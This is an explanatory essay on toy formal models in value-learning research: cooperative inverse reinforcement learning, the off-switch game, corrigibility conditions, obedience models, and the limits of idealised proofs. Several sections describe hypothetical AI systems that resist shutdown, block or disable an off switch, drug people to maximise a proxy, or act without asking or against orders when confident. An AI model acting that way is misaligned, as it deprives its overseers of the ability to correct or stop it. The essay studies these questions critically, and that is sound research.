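# How toy formal models are used to argue for and against value learning

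## Value learning and the small models used to judge it

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed objective. The evidence can be what people do, what they say, or which of two results they pick. Researchers proposed it to address an old worry about automation, that a machine will pursue the goal someone wrote down when that person wanted something else. Researchers disagree about whether it works, and much of the debate relies on formal models small enough to fit on a page. These are typically games of one or two moves in which a "robot" helps a "human" whose wishes it does not know.

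### The trouble with a fixed objective

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) take up a worry raised by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, is the mythical example of choosing the wrong purpose. A textbook example is a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

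More capable systems make the problem worse. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine with the goal of finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. Soares draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that an optimiser whose objective mentions only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, and so destroy what people valued in them.

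Soares argues that patching a flawed objective does not fix it. Suppose a system maximises the number of positive human emotions that a simple recogniser detects. Its best plan is to manufacture huge numbers of animatronic faces. If its designers require real humans, it drugs them. If they also forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each patch rules out one strategy, but the system still maximises the same quantity. A very intelligent system would understand what its designers meant, but this would not solve the problem, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. What a system learns about human wishes therefore has to affect what it pursues.

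These are thought experiments, so they give no estimate of how often written objectives go wrong in practice. But they are a reason to leave the objective open and learn it from evidence.

### Beliefs about what someone wants

A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, with higher numbers for better results. A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, so the two are equivalent in a game with a single scored step. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

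In value learning, the agent is also unsure about the utility function. It starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants. When it receives evidence, it uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

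In a simple example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. With a uniform prior, the average θ is 1/2, so the robot values every item at half a point. Fifty of each is worth 50 points and ninety of one kind is worth 45, so without further evidence the robot makes 50 of each.

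Now the human makes two staples. What the robot should conclude depends on its human model, which is its assumption about how a person's words and actions depend on what they want. Suppose the robot assumes that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above that. Bayes' rule then rules out every value of θ from 1/3 upwards and spreads the probability evenly over the rest, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are now worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. If the robot assumes instead that the human makes whatever is worth most at that moment, it can infer only that θ is below 1/2. The mean is then 1/4, and the ninety staples are worth 67.5.

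| Robot's action | Expected value under the prior | After two staples, cut-off at 1/3 | After two staples, cut-off at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 45 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 15 | 22.5 |

Both human models lead to the choice of staples here, but they produce different posteriors from the same prior and evidence. In some other examples, such a difference would lead to different actions.

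### From watching people to assisting them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the oldest of the methods, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent was maximising, assuming its behaviour was optimal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two flaws as a way to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning will infer a desire for coffee and adopt it as its own. This is easy to fix by making the robot's permanent goal to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, but people who know that a robot is learning from them have reason to teach it instead.

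The office-supplies game shows how large the difference can be. Let θ be 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, the human makes two staples and the robot follows with ninety more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, the robot makes fifty of each and the total is 51. This total is the same whatever θ is, while the all-staples route is worth 92(1 − θ), so teaching gives the higher total whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An IRL algorithm that assumes efficient behaviour does not account for this kind of teaching.

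An assistance game makes the human a player. It is a game in which human and machine share a reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and defined it by these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
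- Θ, the possible reward parameters, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the parameter is θ;
- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, the two players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. R has no separate term for teaching or asking questions, so when these behaviours appear, it is because they raise the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that at least one best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ, which makes small versions of the game much easier to solve. However, any best pair assumes that the human and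 robot have coordinated perfectly in advance, and the researchers consider it infeasible to program both players this way in reality.

Researchers still use the formalism. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier work as limited to small grid worlds, about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has around 10^400 possible parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the central setup from 2016, in which only the human observes a parameter and both players know the prior.

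Developers of commercial language models train them with reward learning from human feedback, so this is the version of value learning that has reached ordinary users. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the job into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a system to maximise it. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) say in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that this procedure can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games. That fairly describes the aim, but the usual procedure fits a single reward function and then optimises against it, so the trained system need not have any explicit probabilities over what people want. The results in the small games depend mainly on those probabilities.

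All of these methods assume that there is something definite to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if human values are truly incommensurable, no "true utility function" exists. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a more tractable problem. People care about far more than they can show in action, so a learner has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is possible because human values have a rational structure that lets a learner infer some of them from others.

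### Corrigibility

A system that is still learning will make mistakes, and its designers may have made mistakes in how it learns. So people will want to be able to step in. Corrigibility means cooperating with human attempts to correct the system or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set at least four conditions for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
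2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has reasons to violate all four. If it maximises some function U, a future in which it keeps doing so usually scores higher on U than one in which someone has switched it off or given it another goal. Learning that the programmers meant to install a different goal does not change this, because the maximiser still rates the alternatives by U.

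More than a year before the CIRL paper appeared, Soares and colleagues argued that uncertainty about U is not enough to make a system cooperate. Their example is a system that maximises the inner satisfaction of all humans and has to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to stop any alarming behaviour by voicing their dissatisfaction. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, because it is uncertain about that, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to end the drugging. The mistake is in the rule that defines what counts as evidence of value, and the system is not uncertain about that rule. The off-switch game, a one-step assistance game in which the robot may leave the decision to the human, is the best-known attempt to show that the right kind of uncertainty does produce cooperation.

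### Toy models and their targets

Soares and colleagues study shutdown in a three-step model. An agent acts, the programmers press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal utility if the button stays unpressed and a fixed bonus for shutting down if they press it. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the bonus is 2, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone gives the agent 6 on average, so if it can block the button by losing 1 unit of utility, it will do so and get 9. If the bonus is 20 instead, the agent does better by getting the button pressed. The paper proves that, in general, too small a bonus gives the agent an incentive to prevent the press, and too large a bonus gives it an incentive to cause one.

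Nobody proposes to build this agent. Soares and colleagues say they do not expect to attach such buttons to real machines, and they call their constructions toy models, a standard term in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted renderings of their targets (the parts of the world they represent), often with only a few causal factors left in. Familiar examples are the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey and Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Such models usually predict badly. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) say it is unsettled what scientists use them to find out, and propose that scientists use them to gain understanding.

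An ecologist can check a predator-prey model by counting fish. An assistance game is harder to check against its target, which is mostly a proposal for machines that do not exist yet. The proposal leaves open which prior to use, how to account for human error, and how the human communicates. The office-supplies game specifies all of these details. It assumes that the human knows θ exactly, and that θ is a single number that never changes and that the robot cannot alter. Each of these is a simplification that some real systems could not rely on.

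### Two research programmes

Most of the models come from two institutions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell directs at the University of California, Berkeley, began work in 2016. According to its *About* page, it aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) proposes replacing the "standard model", in which a machine has a fixed, known objective, with one in which the machine's goal is to help people realise the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is and treats people's behaviour as evidence. The assistance game is one formal version of this. CHAI wanted a foundation on which to rebuild existing branches of AI, from search to reinforcement learning, for objectives that the machine does not fully know. It also had a more modest use in mind for small models, which make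 resistance to shutdown easier to discuss because critics can point to the assumption they reject. Russell grants that the off-switch result is only a partial solution, since a robot with a bad prior may wrongly conclude that it already knows everything about human preferences and then resist shutdown.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, says it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to warning about the race to superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). During its research period, MIRI wanted formal work to provide what testing could not. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask for a precise account of the problem a system is meant to solve and of why the practical system should be expected to solve it. They draw a comparison with chess, which Claude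 Shannon described in 1950 in idealised form as a search through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too large to build, so the description was useless as a program, but it gave people the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts.

MIRI was never against value learning itself; Soares and Fallenstein call a solution to it vital. MIRI and CHAI differ more in how they use small models. CHAI's central results show that a design behaves well under stated assumptions, which CHAI hopes researchers can relax later. MIRI's researchers mostly look for obstacles, reasoning that an incentive that is hard to remove from a three-step model will be no easier to remove from a real machine. Both approaches assume that a model's result also holds for the real system. But a reassuring theorem may hold only because the model's human never errs, and a discouraging one only because the model combines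 utility functions in a way no engineer would choose.

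## The off-switch game as an argument for uncertain objectives

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a fixed bonus for shutting down, whether or not shutting down is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use no such bonus in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot's only goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that its plan was bad. They ask whether this gives the robot enough reason not to disable the switch.

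### The moves and the payoffs

The game concerns one action, a, which is worth U_a to the human. A switched-off robot is worth 0, so a negative U_a means that the human would be better off with the robot off. The human knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this as an opening move by Nature, which draws U_a at random. Play then has two steps:

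1. The robot does a at once, switches itself off, or tells the human that it would like to do a and waits. Doing a at once covers any way of getting round human oversight, such as disabling the switch.
2. If the robot waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead with a.

Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
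|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose a and wait | 0 | U_a |

The human's choice matters only in the last row. Waiting is the robot's way of deferring.

### Why deferring never loses

A rational human in this game lets the robot go ahead when U_a is zero or more and switches it off when U_a is negative. Deferring to the human therefore yields U_a in the first case and 0 in the second. Acting at once always yields U_a, which is worse than deferring when U_a is negative, and switching itself off always yields 0, which is worse when U_a is positive. Since neither alternative beats deferring at any value of U_a, neither can beat it on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to those values.

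The size of the gain follows from the same comparison. Deferring beats acting only when U_a is negative, and then by the loss it avoids. It beats switching off only when U_a is positive, and then by the benefit it keeps. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is its expected advantage over the better of the two alternatives:

Δ = min{ E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0), E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0) }

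If the robot gives positive probability to both good and bad outcomes, both terms are above zero, so deferring is strictly best. If the robot is certain that action a is good, the first term is zero, so deferring only ties with acting.

The proof depends on the link between the human's decision and U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human at the switch with lightning, which can also turn a robot off. Suppose the robot stays on while it waits with probability p, whether or not its plan is good. Waiting is then worth p times the expected value of a, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot with a fixed objective of its own is in much the same position, because pressing the switch gives it no information about what it maximises.

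The robot's uncertainty can be about the world instead of the human's tastes. A robot might know the human's utility function exactly but lack some fact that the human has, and so propose something the human knows to be disastrous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this in a footnote. The proof works for any robot that shares the human's goal and knows less than the human about whether a particular action serves it. Uncertainty about the objective is one way to meet this condition, and a natural one if nobody can write the objective down.

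### A hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking outright is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases, she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 over booking outright comes entirely from the bad bookings Alice stops, which would have been worth −20 on average.

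Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a belief uniform between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, but only just. Shifting the same 100-point range a little further shows how quickly the gain disappears:

| Rob's belief about the booking | Chance that Alice objects | Value of booking outright | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
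|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

For these beliefs, the gain from asking is L²/200, where L is the largest loss that Rob thinks possible. Cutting L to a quarter cuts the gain to a sixteenth, because bad bookings become both rarer and milder. The theorem holds in every row, but in the lower rows Rob gains almost nothing by asking. If interrupting Alice took one point from her score, Rob would still ask in the second row but not in the third.

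### The link to the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a known result about evidence. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of it in 1967. It concerns an agent that can look at some free evidence before choosing between actions. Write p(e) for the probability of seeing evidence e, EU(f) for the expected utility of action f now, and EU(f | e) for its expected utility after seeing e. Good proved that

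Σₑ p(e) · max_f EU(f | e) ≥ max_f EU(f)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the action that looks best now will still be available after any evidence, so the agent can fall back on it and do no worse on average. If some evidence would make another action look better, the agent does better by looking. In the off-switch game, the evidence is Alice's answer, which reveals whether U_a is positive or negative.

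Neth points out that an agent that only learns can hear Alice's no and book the hotel anyway, while a deferring agent has given up that option. If Alice is rational, this difference has no effect. After a no, the Rob who began with a range of −40 to 60 believes the value of booking is uniformly distributed between −40 and 0. Its expected value is now −20, so he would stop even if he were free to go on. He might want to overrule her only if her answer could be wrong.

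Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update by Bayes' rule, and that looking at the information changes neither its options nor its utility function. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet these conditions. Agents that follow some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case and sometimes refuse free information, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. These doubts matter little for the one-step game itself. Deferring there is at least as good as acting for every value of U_a, so even a cautious robot has no reason to refuse, and Alice's decision takes effect without any updating by the robot. The doubts would matter for a robot that has to interpret an answer and then decide for itself what to do.

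### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because the set-up does much of the work. Written out in full, the assumptions are these:

1. The robot's payoff is exactly the human's utility, so its designers have already succeeded in giving it that goal.
2. The human has a definite utility for the action, which a single number can express.
3. The human knows whether that number is positive or negative. As Nalisnick, in *The Off-Switch Problem*, observes, this takes some knowledge of what would happen if the robot went ahead.
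4. The human always acts on that knowledge, and the robot is certain of this.
5. The robot receives the human's decision correctly and abides by it.
6. The robot carries out the same action that it proposed, which Nalisnick thinks may be hard to enforce.
7. The switch works, and shutdown is worth the same whether the human or the robot brings it about.
8. Asking costs nothing and does not change what the human wants.
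9. The robot has no other way to find out about U_a.
10. There is one human, one robot, one proposed action and one decision.
11. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected utility, or at least never picks one that is no better in any case and worse in some.
12. For a strict gain, the robot gives positive probability to both good and bad outcomes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify an important limitation of the game, which is that the robot has no source of evidence besides the human. If it had another, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. This could work better than asking a human who makes mistakes, though it could at best match asking one who never does.

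The list does not require the robot's prior to be accurate. If the human never errs, a robot with badly mistaken beliefs still loses nothing by deferring, although a robot that is wrongly certain has no positive reason to defer. The prior matters much more once the human can make mistakes, because the robot then has to weigh the human's decision against what it already believes.

### When the human makes mistakes

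In the second half of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stop assuming that the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. They argue that the car should not give the child an off switch, because the car is nearly certain what it should do and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

To study the trade-off they use a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

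π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

This human is almost perfectly rational when β is close to zero, and the decision is close to a coin toss when β is very large. At values in between, the human makes mistakes less often as the stakes rise. With β = 10, the human allows 27% of actions worth −10 but fewer than 2% of those worth −40.

If Alice decides in this way with β = 10, asking is worth about 16.5 to the first Rob, whose belief runs from −40 to 60. That is less than the 18 he would get with a perfect Alice, but more than the 10 from booking outright. For the confident Rob, with the same Alice, asking is worth about 39.5 and booking is worth 40, so he books without asking.

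For a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a general formula:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U_a, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. The first term offsets this loss and is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions follow U_a closely. When the second term is larger than the first, the robot stops deferring and instead acts at once if it expects the action to be good, or switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad.

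A robot that is certain how much its action is worth to the human has nothing to learn from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is fully rational, because even a small chance that the human will choose wrongly lowers the expected value of deferring, with no benefit to offset it.

Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but worsens its decisions, so designers can't keep adding uncertainty as a safety margin without making the robot less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot gets a noisy reading of the customer's preferences, and the human gets the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from excess uncertainty is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

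### When disobedience serves the human better

When a person gives a mistaken order, a robot that always obeys will carry it out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which the human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The reward for each action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The paper compares a robot that obeys every order with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

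Milli and colleagues prove that, in expectation, a robot using the posterior mean of the weights does at least as well as the obedient robot at every step. It can do better because it pools evidence from many orders, while the obedient robot relies only on the latest one. If Alice has turned down noisy hotels nine times and then orders one beside a motorway, the robot using the posterior mean may reasonably conclude that she has made a mistake. The two robots behave identically if and only if the human always gives the best possible order, so blind obedience is optimal only for the perfectly rational human of the off-switch theorem.

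The simulations used ten actions and ten features. As the robot learned, its advantage over a blindly obedient robot grew and it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best. With a more erratic human, the robot learned more slowly, but its eventual advantage was larger.

The proof by Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, and they consider it almost certain that a real robot's model will be wrong in places. They therefore do not conclude that designers should build disobedient robots now. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant features was a safer mistake, because it made the robot more obedient than it needed to be.

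The robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates the weights. One common method ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. A robot that uses this method, with a cap on the size of the weights, will follow the human's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The theoretically optimal robot may refuse even the first order. The simpler robot also behaves the same whatever it assumes about how noisy the human is. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest checking the robot's model by having it obey for an initial period. If its own estimates would often have led it to refuse a first order, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience for the time being.

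In the off-switch game, an assistance-game robot defers only when it expects the human's decision to be better than its own. Whether that is safe depends on how well the robot can judge when the human's decision would be better.

### From an incentive to "provably beneficial" AI

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that represents a range of more complicated situations. They say the two players could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race and all AI systems, and they expect the main insight to generalise. They are more modest in their conclusion, where they call uncertainty about the utility function a promising area for research. They leave repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model to future work.

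Russell has used the result to support a larger programme. In *Human Compatible*, he calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he says that the off-switch example provides "at least one case of a provably beneficial system", meaning that the human can expect more reward with the robot available than without it, whatever the human's actual reward function is.

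In the game, a robot that defers to a rational Alice leaves her with U_a when that is positive and with 0 otherwise, so she is never worse off for having it and sometimes better off. This claim concerns what happens to Alice, so it is separate from the claim about incentives, which concerns what the robot expects. It also depends on the robot actually deferring. A robot that is wrongly certain that Alice wants the hotel expects the same payoff from asking as from booking, and if it books, she is worse off.

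Russell limits the claim to "simple cases" and to assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". The slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) put the words "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" under a diagram of the game, but a later slide lists ways in which real people differ from the human in the model: they are computationally limited, inconsistent and sometimes nasty, and their preferences change. The summary of the approach on Russell's lecture slides ends with "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states the theorem more carefully, giving the robot only a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off, but the next sentence drops this qualification and says that in general the robot will defer to human control.

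The theorem refutes the idea that any machine which maximises expected utility must resist shutdown, because one counterexample is enough. It does not show that assistance-game robots defer in general. That claim is false even in the paper that introduced the game, where a confident robot facing an error-prone human acts without asking. Greater capability would not necessarily make a robot more likely to defer. It may help the robot work out what people want, but it may also give the robot more reason to trust its own judgement over theirs.

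Neth describes this as a dilemma for provably beneficial AI. With strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, we can prove interesting guarantees, but many real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but let us prove much less. Neth allows that some assumptions in between might cover enough real systems and still yield interesting guarantees, but thinks we know too little about future AI systems to say.

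Some later work still tries to prove that a robot will defer, but without relying on the robot's uncertainty about its objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. One is for deference, another is for keeping the switch accessible, and another is a capped reward for the task. The robot defers because its designers made deference a goal, whether or not it has anything left to learn from the human.

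## What a simple model can establish

The off-switch theorem concerns a human who never errs and a robot that calculates expected utilities exactly, and neither exists. This alone is no objection, since physicists learn from frictionless planes and economists from traders who know everything. But it raises the question of transfer, meaning whether a model's result also holds for its target, the thing the model represents. Philosophers of science have studied this question in models that predate those about AI.

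Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of idealisation. An Aristotelian idealisation leaves something out, and a Galilean one deliberately distorts something. The off-switch game leaves out bystanders, later decisions and the burden that interruptions place on Alice, the human player. It distorts Alice herself by making her perfectly rational.

### Embedded and autonomous toy models

A model of the Sun and a single planet leaves out every other body in the solar system, but it still gives nearly the right orbit, an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers can get a more accurate orbit by using Newton's laws to add the other planets. Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model like this one embedded because it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, which scientists can use to remove the model's idealisations.

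An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and each moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few steps the grid separates into blocks of one colour, even if the agents would rather live in mixed neighbourhoods. The agents have no income or education, and sociologists have no general law of housing from which to work out what would change if they did.

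Borrowing equations from a good theory does not make a model embedded. The Drăgulescu–Yakovenko model treats people trading money like gas molecules colliding. Two people drawn at random pool their money, then one gets a random share and the other gets the rest. The model reproduces some features of real income distributions. But the physics it copies is well confirmed only for gases, so Reutlinger and colleagues class the model as autonomous.

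The off-switch game is in much the same position as Schelling's model. Its mathematics, which comes from decision theory and game theory, is sound, but it is much less secure as a description of people than Newtonian mechanics is as a description of planets. To model a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to pick a simple formula for the errors, because real decision-making is "complex and hard to model". Nor does any well-tested theory imply that a trained AI system will maximise expected utility using explicit probabilities. Unlike in Schelling's case, engineers could try to build a robot that fits the model, so the assumptions about the robot can serve as a specification, but the assumptions about Alice have to be true of people as they already are.

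### How something could happen and how it does

Reutlinger and colleagues connect this distinction to two kinds of understanding. Scientists have how-actually understanding of a phenomenon when they grasp an explanation whose assumptions are at least approximately true. How-possibly understanding requires only an explanation that could be true. Schelling's model explains how a city could become segregated even if its residents had no strongly racist attitudes, but it doesn't establish whether Chicago became segregated that way.

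The off-switch game might provide more than how-possibly understanding if its false assumptions correctly identify what makes no difference, which is one defence of idealised models. This defence works for the exact shape of the robot's prior, because deferring to a rational Alice is at least as good as acting whatever that shape is. It doesn't work for the assumption that Alice is rational, because her rationality affects whether deferring is at least as good.

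Another defence is that a model describes a tendency, which would appear if nothing else interfered. Uncertainty would then push a robot towards deference, even if other influences pushed it the other way. Applying this to a real robot requires a rule for combining those influences. The off-switch game's formula covers one opposing influence, Alice's mistakes, by weighing the harm they do against what her decision reveals. It doesn't cover a training process that leaves the robot with some goal other than Alice's. Reutlinger and colleagues find that neither defence works straightforwardly for Schelling's model, and the defences work only a little better for the off-switch game.

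How-possibly understanding can show that something is possible, or that it is not inevitable. It can also lead to better models. When economists let the people in the gas-like model save part of their money, the model fitted income data more closely. Making the human noisily rational was a similar step toward realism in the off-switch game. But more realism can make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström modelled youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents based on demographic data, and Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that researchers can understand a model of that size.

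### Robustness analysis

Robustness analysis tests whether a result still holds when the assumptions change. A modeller can change the numbers, change the rules the agents follow, or rebuild the model in a different mathematical form.

The table below varies the hotel booking example from the previous section. It shows how much Rob gains by asking Alice, compared with the better of booking outright and dropping the idea. Each row uses a different range for what the booking is worth, with Rob's belief spread evenly over that range. Each column uses a different level of noise in Alice's decisions, measured by β.

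| Rob's belief about the booking | Alice never errs | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| −1 to 99 | 0.005 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −3.1 |

Deference is robust in the top two rows but fragile in the bottom two. When the best possible outcome is many times β, asking is worthwhile only if the largest loss Rob considers possible is more than about 1.5 times β.

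The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related test for extreme idealisations. Scientists can apply a conclusion about an ideal case to real systems if those systems behave more like the ideal one as their properties get closer to it. Rob's payoffs pass this test because every row approaches its first column as β shrinks. His choices may fail it, because a Rob who is certain that the booking is good loses nothing by asking a perfect Alice, but will not ask one who makes even rare mistakes.

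When a result fails a robustness test, the failure can matter for policy. Rubin and Šešelja, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss a well-known model by Hong and Page that people have used to argue that diverse groups outperform groups of experts. The result does not necessarily hold when the model represents expertise more realistically. Schelling's result holds under many changes to his model, but this does not show that it explains segregation in any particular city, where institutional racism may be the main cause.

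Šešelja points out that robustness analysis can miss an unrealistic assumption shared by every version of a model. In the table above, every cell assumes that Rob wants what Alice wants and knows how noisy her choices are, so changing β can't test either assumption. Šešelja proposes using data, either to fit the model's parameters and mechanisms or to check its predictions. For instance, one model predicted that members of a minority could end up disadvantaged simply because their group is small, and a later experiment found evidence of this. For value learning, data on human choices could replace the convenient formula for Alice's errors, and experiments on trained systems could test the assumptions about Rob.

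### What a no-go result leaves open

Many of the formal arguments against value learning are no-go results, proofs that a goal cannot be reached under stated assumptions. Physicists have long misread such proofs. In 1932, John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that hidden variables could not complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed what he was trying to prove. Other physicists were still citing the proof as decisive in 1963, and the general view changed only after John Bell's 1966 paper.

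Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, identifies five elements of a no-go result:

- G, the goal;
- F, the framework, which can be pure mathematics, a physical theory or a model;
- P, the physical assumptions;
- M, the mathematical structures and methods that represent them;
- B, background assumptions that the proof does not start from but that physicists want to keep.

The proof derives something from F, P and M that contradicts G, or that permits G only by violating B. At least one element then has to go:

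¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M

The proof does not settle which one. People usually give up G, since it is the one thing that nobody has achieved yet.

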